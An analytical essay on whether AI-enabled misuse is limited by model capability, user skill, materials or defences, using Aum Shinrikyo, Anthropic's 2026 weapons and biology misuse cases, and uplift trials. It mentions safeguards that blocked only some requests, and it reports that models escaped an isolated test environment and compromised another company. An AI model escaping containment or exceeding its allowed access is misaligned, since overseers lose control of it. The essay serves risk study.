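# Whether AI-Enabled Misuse Is Limited by Capability or by Human Ingenuity

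## What could limit misuse, and how the question can be tested

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. It includes automated fraud, fabricated images, break-ins at computer networks and, most seriously, help with biological or chemical weapons. Misuse does not require the system to malfunction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes misuse from misalignment on this basis, because in misuse the harmful aim comes from the user and the AI changes what that user can accomplish.

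How much AI changes misuse depends on what was stopping the user before. If models cannot yet do the hard parts, each better model brings more harm unless someone adds safeguards. Models may already be capable enough, but users may not know how to direct them or may not have thought of the most damaging uses. If users lack skill, a program that makes an existing model easy to direct may lead to more harm than a better model would. The obstacle may also be something else, such as a laboratory supply users cannot buy or a bank's fraud checks. If a material is missing, models and users could both improve a good deal with little effect on the harm done.

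### Model capability and three kinds of ingenuity

Model capability means what an AI model can do when directed well, regardless of who directs it. A model does not show everything it can do on the first request. Getting it to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training, is called elicitation. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a "capability elicitation problem" in which developers discover abilities by trial and error, so a failed test may only mean that nobody has yet found the right approach. The paper cites a finding that putting the words "Take a deep breath" before a task improved a model's performance.

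"Ingenuity" is a looser word, and people who call it the real limit may mean any of three things. The first is operating skill, the technical knowledge to carry out a harmful task oneself or to direct a model through it. A fraudster without this skill cannot tell whether a program written by a model works, or what to ask for when it fails. The second is assembly skill, the ability to combine models, software and services into a working system. The third is invention, the ability to think of a new harmful use.

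Assembly skill has become more important with the spread of agents, which are AI models that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. A model becomes an agent through a harness (also called scaffolding), the software that gives it tools, memory and a plan of work. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to the rest of the car. Because one person can build a harness and give it away, a shortage of assembly skill among criminals can end quickly without any of them learning to build one. The same is true of a shortage of operating skill, to the extent that the builder can write that skill into the software.

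Invention is harder to study, partly because it is hard to separate from hearing about someone else's idea. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), a paper about tools that fabricate images and voices, treats as separate questions whether malicious actors know that a capability exists and believe it can help them, whether they need programming experience to use it, and whether the return is good enough for them to keep going. A criminal can learn that a capability exists by reading the news. Defenders do not reliably predict which uses will catch on. Goldstein and Sastry recount that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing the source code for encryption would let the Soviets into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police.

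### Motive, access, materials, money and defences

Motive is the most basic of the limits that have little to do with the model's capability or the user's ingenuity. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that ability and the wish to kill on a large scale may be negatively correlated, because someone trained well enough to release a plague usually has a career and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will break this link by giving expert ability to people who want to kill but lack an expert's discipline. He also concedes that there is a gap between what models make possible and what violent people choose to do, since a project that takes months may not appeal to them even with a model to guide it. He calls this flimsy protection, which seems fair because only one person in many millions has to attempt such an attack.

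Access means reaching both a capable model and the target. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts. It cannot do either with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without its supervision.

Materials matter most where the harm is physical. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the example that an explanation of uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and cannot fully get from written instructions, is hard to classify as either materials or operating skill. A person may have the equipment and the protocol and still fail in the lab. Amodei expects models to coach people past such failures interactively, much as technical support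 helps someone fix a broken computer.

A lack of money can limit misuse even when everything else is in place. CrowdStrike followed four groups that used AI agents for hacking and found that the two with simple harnesses still broke into numerous organisations. The firm concluded that the main barrier to running such campaigns at scale was the budget for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, rather than the difficulty of the engineering (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

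Defences could also limit misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports experts' judgement that an intruder's movement inside a network depends more on how the target has divided that network than on the intruder's sophistication, and that no level of AI capability would overcome this. The second claim now looks doubtful. According to the CSIS analysis, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, moved across systems and compromised another company, Hugging Face.

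Whether any of these limits stops a person depends on the resources that person already has. The CSIS analysis compares the harmful outcome to a gate at some height, and the actor's expertise, money, equipment, staff and access to a ladder that AI extends. The same model can therefore leave someone with no training in the field well short of the gate but get a well-equipped organisation through it.

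### The binding constraint: an invented fraud

Economists who advise poor countries face a similar problem. Almost everything in a struggling economy could be better, but a government can fix only a few things at a time. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed looking for the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would do the most for growth. For misuse, the binding constraint is the limit whose easing would most increase the chance or scale of harm.

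Take an invented fraud with three stages. The fraudster must plan it, carry out the technical work, and get the result past the victim's defences. Suppose that planning succeeds with a chance of 0.9, technical execution with a chance of 0.1 and getting past the defences with a chance of 0.3. The whole fraud succeeds only if all three do:

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.027

That is a little under 3 in 100. Now an AI model raises technical execution to 0.8 and changes nothing else:

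0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216

The chance of success has risen eightfold. We can find the binding constraint by treating each stage as certain in turn and comparing how much the overall chance of success rises.

| | Total before AI | Total after AI |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 0.027 | 0.216 |
| Planning made certain | 0.030 | 0.240 |
| Execution made certain | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| Passing defences made certain | 0.090 | 0.720 |

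Before AI, execution limited the fraud far more than anything else did. With AI, the defences are the main limit, and a better model that raised execution from 0.8 to 1 would add only about 0.05 to the fraud's chance of success. A model that excelled at planning would have made almost no difference at any point. To return the fraud to its old success rate, defenders would have to cut its chance of getting past them from 0.3 to 0.0375.

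A stage with a higher figure can matter more than the one with the lowest, because some obstacles are easier to overcome than others. If the best available model could lift execution only from 0.1 to 0.15, while a corrupt employee could lift the chance of passing the defences from 0.3 to 0.9, the employee would give the fraudster twice the chance of success that the model would (0.081 against 0.0405). *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) takes this practical approach to hacking. It defines a bottleneck as a stage of an attack that presents significant hurdles for the attacker, uses records of real incidents to find such stages, and then considers which of them AI could make easier.

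### What the multiplication assumes

Each figure in the example is conditional on the stages before it. The 0.3 is the chance of getting past the defences given that the plan and the technical work have succeeded, and it may not hold for badly made attempts. It could therefore change when AI changes who reaches the last stage. Novices who get through execution with the model's help might produce cruder work than the few experts who used to get that far. If only one in ten of the novices' attempts gets past the defences, the total is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072, a third of the figure above. Improving one stage while holding the others fixed is a simplification that sometimes gives a badly wrong total.

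The number of steps that misuse requires also matters. *Who Should We Fear More*, a simple mathematical model of biological risk, treats a release as a chain of independent steps and assumes many weak actors and a few powerful ones. When the chain is long, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the chain shortens, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. As a rough illustration, if an expert has a 0.9 chance of completing each step and a novice has a 0.5 chance, the expert is about 350 times as likely to complete ten steps, but only about six times as likely to complete three. If there are a hundred novices for every expert, novices account for most of the danger in the three-step case. An AI system that removes steps can therefore change which actors pose the most danger, even if it makes nobody better at the steps that remain.

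When attempts take little time or money, the chance that any one succeeds can be badly misleading. A single fraud with a 0.027 chance of success will probably fail, but someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. AI could therefore greatly increase harm by making attempts quicker or less expensive, even if it did not improve the chance of success at any stage. This reasoning applies much better to email fraud than to a weapon that takes a year to build. It also does not hold if the attempts are not independent, since a filter that catches the first message may catch every copy.

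Attackers also adapt. One who fails against a well-defended bank moves on to a worse-defended one, and defenders change their methods after a loss, so a figure such as 0.3 applies only at one point in time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds risk factors instead of multiplying them, but for a different reason. A multiplied score drops to zero when one factor is absent or unclear, and the scores were meant to help decide which cases deserve attention, not to predict which attacks succeed.

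### Uplift, and the tools people already have

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other tools they already have. In the invented fraud, the chance of success is 0.216 with AI and 0.027 if the fraudster works alone, an uplift of 0.189. If he could have bought a ready-made kit that raised technical execution to 0.6, his chance without AI would have been 0.162, and the same model would have given him an uplift of only 0.054.

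*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a user's effective capability as a function of the user's own capability, the AI's capability and the outside access available to the user. The function has no numbers in it, and the paper does not assume that assistance always helps. It says nobody can show that assistance helps without stating what they are comparing against.

Researchers have not always compared chatbots with existing alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got chatbots to name four potential pandemic pathogens and give instructions for making them. The result drew attention from policymakers and the press. But the exercise did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, and later studies that did had more mixed results. The right comparison also depends on the risk being studied. For hacking, Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing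 a model with specialised software, a single person using that software, or a large team of people and machines. A model may perform far better than one of these but add nothing to another.

### Three positions

One view is that AI now supplies the capability offenders used to lack, so intent is enough. Meyers told ABC News that this is true of the newest hacking tools, and Amodei fears the same for biology.

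Others hold that skill in directing and assembling AI still separates dangerous actors from the rest. Guru and colleagues, who investigate misuse at Anthropic, write that orchestration has replaced technical skill as the dividing line among hackers. In the terms used above, they think the limit has moved from operating skill to assembly skill.

A third position is that materials, defences or incentives matter more than capability or ingenuity. This position is strongest for weapons. The CSIS analysis takes roughly this view of biology and nuclear arms, but treats hacking as a field where models can already do most of what is required by themselves. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) set out the chain of steps a misuse needs to cause harm, and argue that policy should restrict some of the non-AI capabilities in that chain as well as some of the AI ones.

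### Plausibility, performance and observed use

All three positions have evidence to support them, much of it sound. Goldstein and Sastry's framework helps explain why. It divides the question of whether people will use a given AI system for a given harm into three stages.

*Plausibility* is whether the system can do the harmful thing even once. Testers mostly assess it by red-teaming, which means playing an adversary and trying to draw the behaviour out. A major advantage of red-teaming is that it can be done before release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers typically use such tests to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary capabilities. That argument is weak if the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. Goldstein and Sastry propose a safety margin, under which testers should treat misuse as plausible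 if a model falls just short and further training or better tools might close the gap.

*Performance*, which includes uplift, is how reliably and cheaply the system does the task and how much better it is than the alternatives. Researchers measure it with methods such as standard question sets, cost estimates and experiments with people. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry cite, researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by AI, and the offices answered the AI letters only a few per cent less often. This is good evidence that machine-written letters could pass as letters from constituents, but not that anyone plans to send them. For graver harms, researchers cannot run the informative experiment because it would mean equipping a real propaganda agency or testing a real pathogen.

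Investigators of *observed use* look at company monitoring, journalism, open sources and incident databases to find out whether people misuse AI in practice, and if so who does it, how often and for what exactly. This evidence concerns actual offenders, so investigators don't have to guess at their intentions. But it is incomplete because offenders hide, and if those who escape notice differ from those who are caught, the record will be misleading however many cases it includes.

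The invented fraud shows how much accurate findings can differ. A red team would report that the model can do the technical work. A trial with volunteers might find that it raises their success rate at that stage from 0.1 to 0.8. Now suppose that ten people in a country try the fraud in a given year, and that investigators detect one in five of the successes and trace it to AI. The chance that the year's record contains no cases is about 64 per cent, so an accurate report could find no sign of the misuse in a year when AI had made the fraud eight times as likely to work. Evidence can also make AI's effect look larger than it is. A forum full of criminals using chatbots shows that they find them convenient, but may show very little uplift.

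Test results also depend on who is directing the model. A test run by a laboratory's own specialists comes close to measuring the model's capability, while a test with novices also reflects their skill in operating it. If both groups attempt the same task with the same model, the gap between their results is one of the better clues to whether skill is the binding constraint. Such comparisons are rare, and when a trial takes months to organise, its results may apply to a model that has since been replaced. Evidence from observed use also goes out of date, because people who ignored one generation of tools may take up the next.

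None of the three stages can test for a misuse that nobody has thought of, because researchers have to name a harmful use before they can test for it. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that their framework can reduce uncertainty only for uses that somebody has already conceived of. If a misuse is missing from the record, offenders may have been unable to carry it out, nobody may have thought of it, or somebody may have thought of it and no investigator knew what to look for.

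## Weapons and biological cases before and since AI

Few non-state groups have seriously tried to build weapons that could kill thousands of people, so researchers argue over a small number of cases. The best documented is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that worked on biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Aum had money, scientists and a leader who wanted to bring on the apocalypse, so its case is useful for studying what can hold a group back besides a lack of motive or funding.

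### Aum Shinrikyo

Much of what outsiders know about the cult comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with insiders, some of them on death row. Bleek worked on part of that research and uses it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* to describe the cult's biological weapons work.

By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Several times between 1990 and 1993, it produced large quantities of material and released them in and around Tokyo. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, not even the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves.

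Bleek thinks Aum's biological project most likely failed because the cult never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism it worked on. Its head biologist had trained with viruses but lacked the practical experience with bacteria that the work required. When one product had no effect on test animals, the cult released it anyway. Bleek thinks the project would probably have failed even with a dangerous strain, because the members would have struggled to grow it, would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and had no effective way to spread it.

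When a project would have failed at several points, nobody can tell from its history which one was the binding constraint. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 0.1 chance of getting through each of four stages, so it succeeds one time in ten thousand. Perfect help with any single stage raises that only to one in a thousand, and an investigator might fairly call the help worthless. Help that raised all four stages to 0.5 would bring the chance of success to about one in sixteen, a more than six-hundredfold increase. Aum's failure is therefore fairly reassuring about narrow help, such as a leaked protocol, but much less so about an adviser that is moderately good at everything.

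Several writers blame Aum Shinrikyo's failures on its organisation more than on the science. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) argues that sound scientific judgement does not flourish in a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent group. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) likewise blames fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological restrictions and capricious leadership.

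The culture cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same leader presided over a chemical programme that did kill people. Aum's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 left 13 dead and more than 6,000 injured, according to Fox News' *Study*. When his team first published its findings, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said the difference was that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The comparison is rough, since the two programmes needed different people and facilities, but they had more or less the same leadership and money, which is rare in case histories.

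Aum also had time, and its members went back to work after each failure. When neighbours complained about the smell from one of the cult's buildings, the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. According to Fox News, the Danzig study treats persistence as the key to the cult's success with nerve gas, because terrorists use time for trial and error. A tool that shortened each trial would help such a group.

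*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that, after Aum, several senior public figures and political scientists in the United States predicted a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No such attack occurred in the next quarter-century. Possible explanations include technical difficulty and pressure on the groups most likely to try. Barnett, Maher and Winter (2021), in *Literature Review*, summarise research on al-Qaeda, whose leaders personally directed a fairly sophisticated weapons effort in the 1990s. After 2001, counterterrorism forced the organisation to scatter, and its cells turned to cruder devices.

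### Invention and imitation

Aum had many ideas. Bleek records that members were fascinated by plasma guns and by mirrors several miles across that would float in space, and that some visited an archive in Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. Cropley and colleagues define "malevolent creativity" as creativity that a group considers necessary for its goals and fully intends to use to harm others. In their scheme, as Barnett and colleagues explain, a creative product has to work as well as be new, so researchers who study malevolent creativity would give Aum little credit for these ideas.

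The same review uses a distinction from *Malevolent creativity in terrorist organizations* between creativity, which means coming up with ideas, and innovation, which means carrying them out. Only creativity is invention in the sense that matters here. Aum had a good deal of creativity but gained very little from it, because innovation depends on operating and assembly skill.

Successful attackers have mostly recombined existing methods and technologies. In 2010 a US defence agency brought specialists together to examine seven cases of terrorist innovation between 1968 and 2005. Rasmussen and Hafez (2010), in *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, report a consensus that such innovation is usually gradual and usually a response to a practical problem. The attacks of 11 September 2001 combined hijacking with suicide bombing. In 1973 the Basque group ETA dug a tunnel under a Madrid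 street to kill the Spanish prime minister, an idea that came partly from its own members' escape from prison through a tunnel. *Terrorist Innovation* (2016) contains the stronger claim that the technologies terrorists use are never completely new.

Martha Crenshaw, a political scientist at the workshop, objected to the conclusion that innovation is rare. If adapting an old method counts, groups innovate all the time. Her objection is partly about how to define innovation, but it also matters in practice because an attack made entirely of familiar parts can still surprise defenders. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke quote the analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who says he and others wrongly imagined that terrorists would use drones as the American military did and would lose to superior airpower. Instead, the Islamic State adapted small drones to its own purposes.

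The seven cases cannot show how often a lack of ideas stops a group, because the organisers chose innovations that somebody had carried out. The participants asked for research on innovations that failed or never spread. Coded samples of attacks provide some broader evidence. Logan, Ligon and Derrick (2019), in *Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks*, found that novelty, relevance and elegance were separate dimensions of an attack, so a novel attack need not be effective. Logan, Damadzic and colleagues (2021), in *Constraints to malevolent innovation in terrorist attacks*, found that constraints inside an organisation seemed to push it towards novel tactics but could also make the attack fail. Groups under pressure seem to find new ideas more easily than the means to make them work.

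Islamic State supporters' use of AI so far fits this pattern. Broekaert and Clarke found them using it mainly for propaganda images, news bulletins and translation, which extended what they already did. In the chatrooms the pair studied, talk of using AI in attacks was more common than signs of technical success. On this evidence, violent groups are rarely limited by a shortage of original ideas, since old ideas would do great harm if the groups could carry them out.

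### Tacit knowledge and the organisations that hold it

The literature on tacit knowledge tries to explain why carrying them out is so hard. Its best-known argument, made by MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, is that designing nuclear weapons depends on skills that exist only in people. If the designers died without training successors, they argued, the bomb would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted to build it again would have to repeat something like the original process of discovery.

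*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the two sociologists, draws its historical evidence from attempts to copy an American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists were among the most sophisticated in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, yet the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain's attempt to copy the same bomb also took longer than the original, even though several British scientists had worked on it. American weapons designers also insisted to the sociologists that computer programs of up to a million lines had not removed the need for human judgement.

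These comparisons do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this alone took a massive effort. The British case arguably counts slightly against their argument, because Britain had people with first-hand experience and was still slow. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an admittedly incomplete list of what a nuclear state needs, from fissile material and processing plants to money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A shortage of any of these could also cause a delay of several years.

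The most developed account of the biological cases is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012). She studied past programmes, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, South Africa and Aum, and concluded that having the right information and even the right experts does not guarantee a weapon. Success also depended on how managers organised the work and on the social environment in which people shared what they knew. In a later book with the same main title (2015), she describes bioweapons development as slow and expensive, with results that rarely match expectations whatever the investment.

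Secrecy makes the difficulty worse, because a hidden programme has to restrict who talks to whom. It also hindered Aum in other ways. According to Bleek, the cult avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared investigators could trace a purchase. In 1990 it dismantled its weapons facilities because it took the arrest of three leaders over a land deal as a sign that a raid was coming.

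Programmes can also lose expertise. Broekaert and Clarke write that the quality of the Islamic State's vehicle bombs declined towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017. They attribute this mainly to the deaths of skilled engineers, though the besieged group was presumably also short of supplies.

### Whether tacit knowledge will remain a barrier

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this tradition has created a false sense of security and that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge are flawed. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. His success shows that practical difficulty doesn't stop everyone. But his work was chemical, and if Danzig is right about recipes and feel, the case may not carry over well to living organisms.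 Brent and McKelvey also picked the case after he had succeeded, and nobody knows how many people have tried something similar and given up.

Perhaps a better argument for their side is that much of the knowledge experts call tacit has simply not been written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and so transfer "by impersonal means", such as documents and computer files. An AI model is also impersonal, but unlike a document it could provide the interactive coaching that Amodei expects. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes a test in which several models outperformed most expert virologists at troubleshooting practical laboratory work, so it must be possible to express at least some bench skill in text. Only trials with people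 can settle whether a novice can act on that text.

A group can also recruit people with the skills it lacks. Gary Ackerman, who studies terrorism, told the 2010 workshop that terrorists were unlikely to become scientists but that a scientist could become a terrorist. Recruits still need the relevant expertise, as Aum found with its virologist. Buying equipment saves less time than it might seem to. Mackenzie and Spinardi note that Iraq, among the most successful buyers of nuclear equipment, still needed time to learn to operate what it had bought.

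Defenders of the older view reply that bench skill is only part of the problem. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, analysts overestimate explicit knowledge and underestimate the work of joining the stages of a programme into a lasting system. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied the argument to AI in an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), where she said that new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create. That was a fair description of the chatbots of early 2024. Agents now write, run and correct programs themselves, so her point is weaker for software problems, though it still applies where somebody has to handle living material.

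Much of the disagreement is about whether help has to come through an organisation. Most of the obstacles that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes arise when many people must learn from one another under restrictions. If a model can replace some of those people, the programme becomes smaller and easier to run in secret. If the programme lacks people to do the physical work, a model can advise the remaining staff but cannot do that work.

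### The weapons cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Many were hacking cases, but six concerned conventional weapons, three of them in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the six, people used Anthropic's model, Claude, to help develop weapons systems. In the other two, they used it to procure goods or collect intelligence.

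The Yemeni case is the only one in which Anthropic reports a live field test. A cell in northern Yemen was running three programmes, one for a guided rocket and two for larger missiles. Its members adapted open-source software to commodity hardware, using Claude in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies of the model at once and gave each a role, as in a small engineering team. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The cell fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed, since its members returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

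Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, but it has evidence that the members had already built simulation tools that run without Claude. Closing their accounts will therefore not have undone all their progress.

These people already had a rocket, somewhere to fire it and enough engineering knowledge to direct the work. Claude gave them programming labour, which offered a way to keep the team small. That would matter more to a secret cell, where every additional member might talk, than to a legitimate company, which can advertise for programmers. The aftermath of the test also recalls Danzig's point about trial and error. The model could not prevent the failure, but it was available the same day for work on the next attempt.

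Anthropic believes the Russian development case involved a small, specialised freelance team that took on both civilian and military work. The team had ties to a regional university and claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not verify. From mid-May 2026 its members used Claude to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets and strike without a human decision. They had suitable electronics, ran simulations and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that a swarm ever flew.

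The actors in the other two development cases had links to China's defence industry or its military research institutions. One drafted a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and had Claude criticise successive drafts in the role of a hostile expert. The other produced 12 versions of a suite of electronic-warfare software. Anthropic concludes that in all four cases the actors used Claude on weapons technology they already had expertise in and access to.

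None of these people were novices, and the clearest gain was in speed. Its size is hard to estimate because nobody can compare the Yemeni cell with a similar one that had only open-source software and a few hired programmers. A weapon that failed or stayed in simulation does not prove the uplift was small, because engineers expect early tests to fail.

### The biological cases

Anthropic is more guarded about biology, describing five cases without naming the institutions, countries or organisms. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. All of the work was dual-use, meaning it could serve medicine or public health as well as a weapons programme.

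| Case | Who they were and what they had | What Claude contributed | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virologists with links to civilian and military institutions, who used a shared AI platform | Nothing on the original grant application, which Anthropic's filters blocked; later, editing of research write-ups | Beyond the proposal stage |
| 2 | A researcher in a credible institution, whose group probably had the biological material already | Study planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Very early planning |
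| 3 | An applicant from a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities | A complete grant application in about an hour | A finished application |
| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme with a stated medical goal | Help in building a database and computational tools | Computational work; Anthropic describes no laboratory results |
| 5 | A researcher in a national research programme | Help with computational projects and quarterly progress reports | Computational work; Anthropic describes no laboratory results |

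Anthropic judged the help in the second case to be mainly clerical, but the models involved were from its weakest class because its filters blocked the work on stronger ones. The company says a more capable model would have provided substantially more help. Its tests in 2025 clearly showed that the models of that time could not meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it no longer gives that assurance about its current models.

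Claude's work in the third case is harder to call clerical, since it supplied the central hypothesis and the experimental and statistical plans as well as the prose. But the applicant's laboratory had the facilities, and presumably staff who could have written the application themselves, only more slowly. Much work also remains between a grant application and a result.

These scientists started with far more of what they needed than Aum did. They had relevant training and institutional support, and some worked where colleagues could teach one another and suitable facilities already existed. They faced few of the obstacles that stopped the cult. In two of the five cases, the document at issue was a funding application, which suggests that money and time were among the things they were short of. AI can save them time, and it may help them get money if it writes a persuasive application, but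 they didn't need it to train them as biologists.

The evidence is weakest on intent. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation." In the first case, he said, the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, though it found such work at a military institution concerning. Anthropic says that unsophisticated actors tend to declare malice openly, while more capable ones can make their work look beneficial. This is plausible, but it means that innocent and guilty researchers look much the same from outside, and some of the five cases may not be misuse at all. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that institutions linked to states of concern covertly use its models for substantial dual-use research, not as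 evidence of an imminent biological threat with uplift from Claude.

Anthropic presents these cases as its most notable and novel finds, not as typical misuse. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic sees only activity on its own platform, and even there it had a limited view of the Yemeni cell's wider programme. The cases also provide little evidence about the strongest models, since none involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos classes.

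The absence of novices from all these cases is therefore hard to interpret. It may mean that people without training still cannot get far enough to be worth reporting, as the history of Aum suggests. But Anthropic designed its biological filters largely to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and an attempt that ends in a refusal leaves little to report in a case study. A novice whom Claude refused could also have switched to an open-weight model, where Anthropic would not see the attempt.

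## Trials that give people AI help

Misuse records contain little evidence about what novices can do with a capable model, but researchers can test this in experiments. They assign participants at random to work with or without AI, then compare the two groups' performance. The difference is a direct estimate of uplift.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a good deal from AI, while less-skilled teams that used it did worse. The agents may have caused this, but the organisers did not decide who used them, so the beginners who turned to an agent may already have been weaker than those who didn't.

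A model's test score has no comparison group. It also depends on questions that experts wrote in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. After models had beaten most expert virologists at troubleshooting, it was still unclear how much this would help a novice at the bench, according to a researcher who then helped to test novices in a laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the researcher's account. A trial with novices reflects their operating skill as well as the model's capability, so finding the binding constraint also requires results from experts and from the model alone.

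### Trials of written plans

The first randomised trials asked people to write plans, which is cheaper and safer than having them work in a laboratory. In a study published in 2024, the research organisation RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In a study of written answers that OpenAI published the same year, biology experts and students with its GPT-4 model did slightly better than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

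Both results are now out of date. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and its trial had only 15 teams, so it could have missed anything short of a very large effect.

By 2025 at least one developer was getting different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found notable uplift in trials where novices used its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models on tasks about acquiring biological weapons. The paper says this finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. It also notes that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as eight to ten people.

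In a much larger trial, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 people with at most some undergraduate study in the relevant field. Each wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group had only a search engine, and another had a model that had not yet been released. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second, so that the researchers could distinguish help with a new plan from help with an existing one. Experts scored every plan without knowing whether AI had contributed to it.

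Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The model helped people with the non-technical side of existing chemical plans, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. A real but smaller benefit could have failed the standard, so the biological result does not mean the model was useless.

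The experts also rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69 per cent of the chemical cases and 19 per cent of the biological ones, yet neither field showed material uplift. A developer who had looked only at the model's answers would have expected a risk in all four fields.

Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' estimates of what would have worked. Amazon added radiological safeguards before the wider release and found on retesting that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

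### Novices, experts and models on the same questions

Zhang and colleagues come closest to making the comparison that can distinguish a user's limits from a model's. They collected scores from novices without AI, novices with AI, experts without AI, and models working alone.

Two groups of novices took part. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered multiple-choice and written biology questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people, who could program and had a background in science or engineering, did longer computing tasks. Most did a single task, either with AI or without. The eight sets of questions covered practical virology, molecular biology, general scientific knowledge and biological programming. All the work took place on a computer, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants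 with AI could use several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

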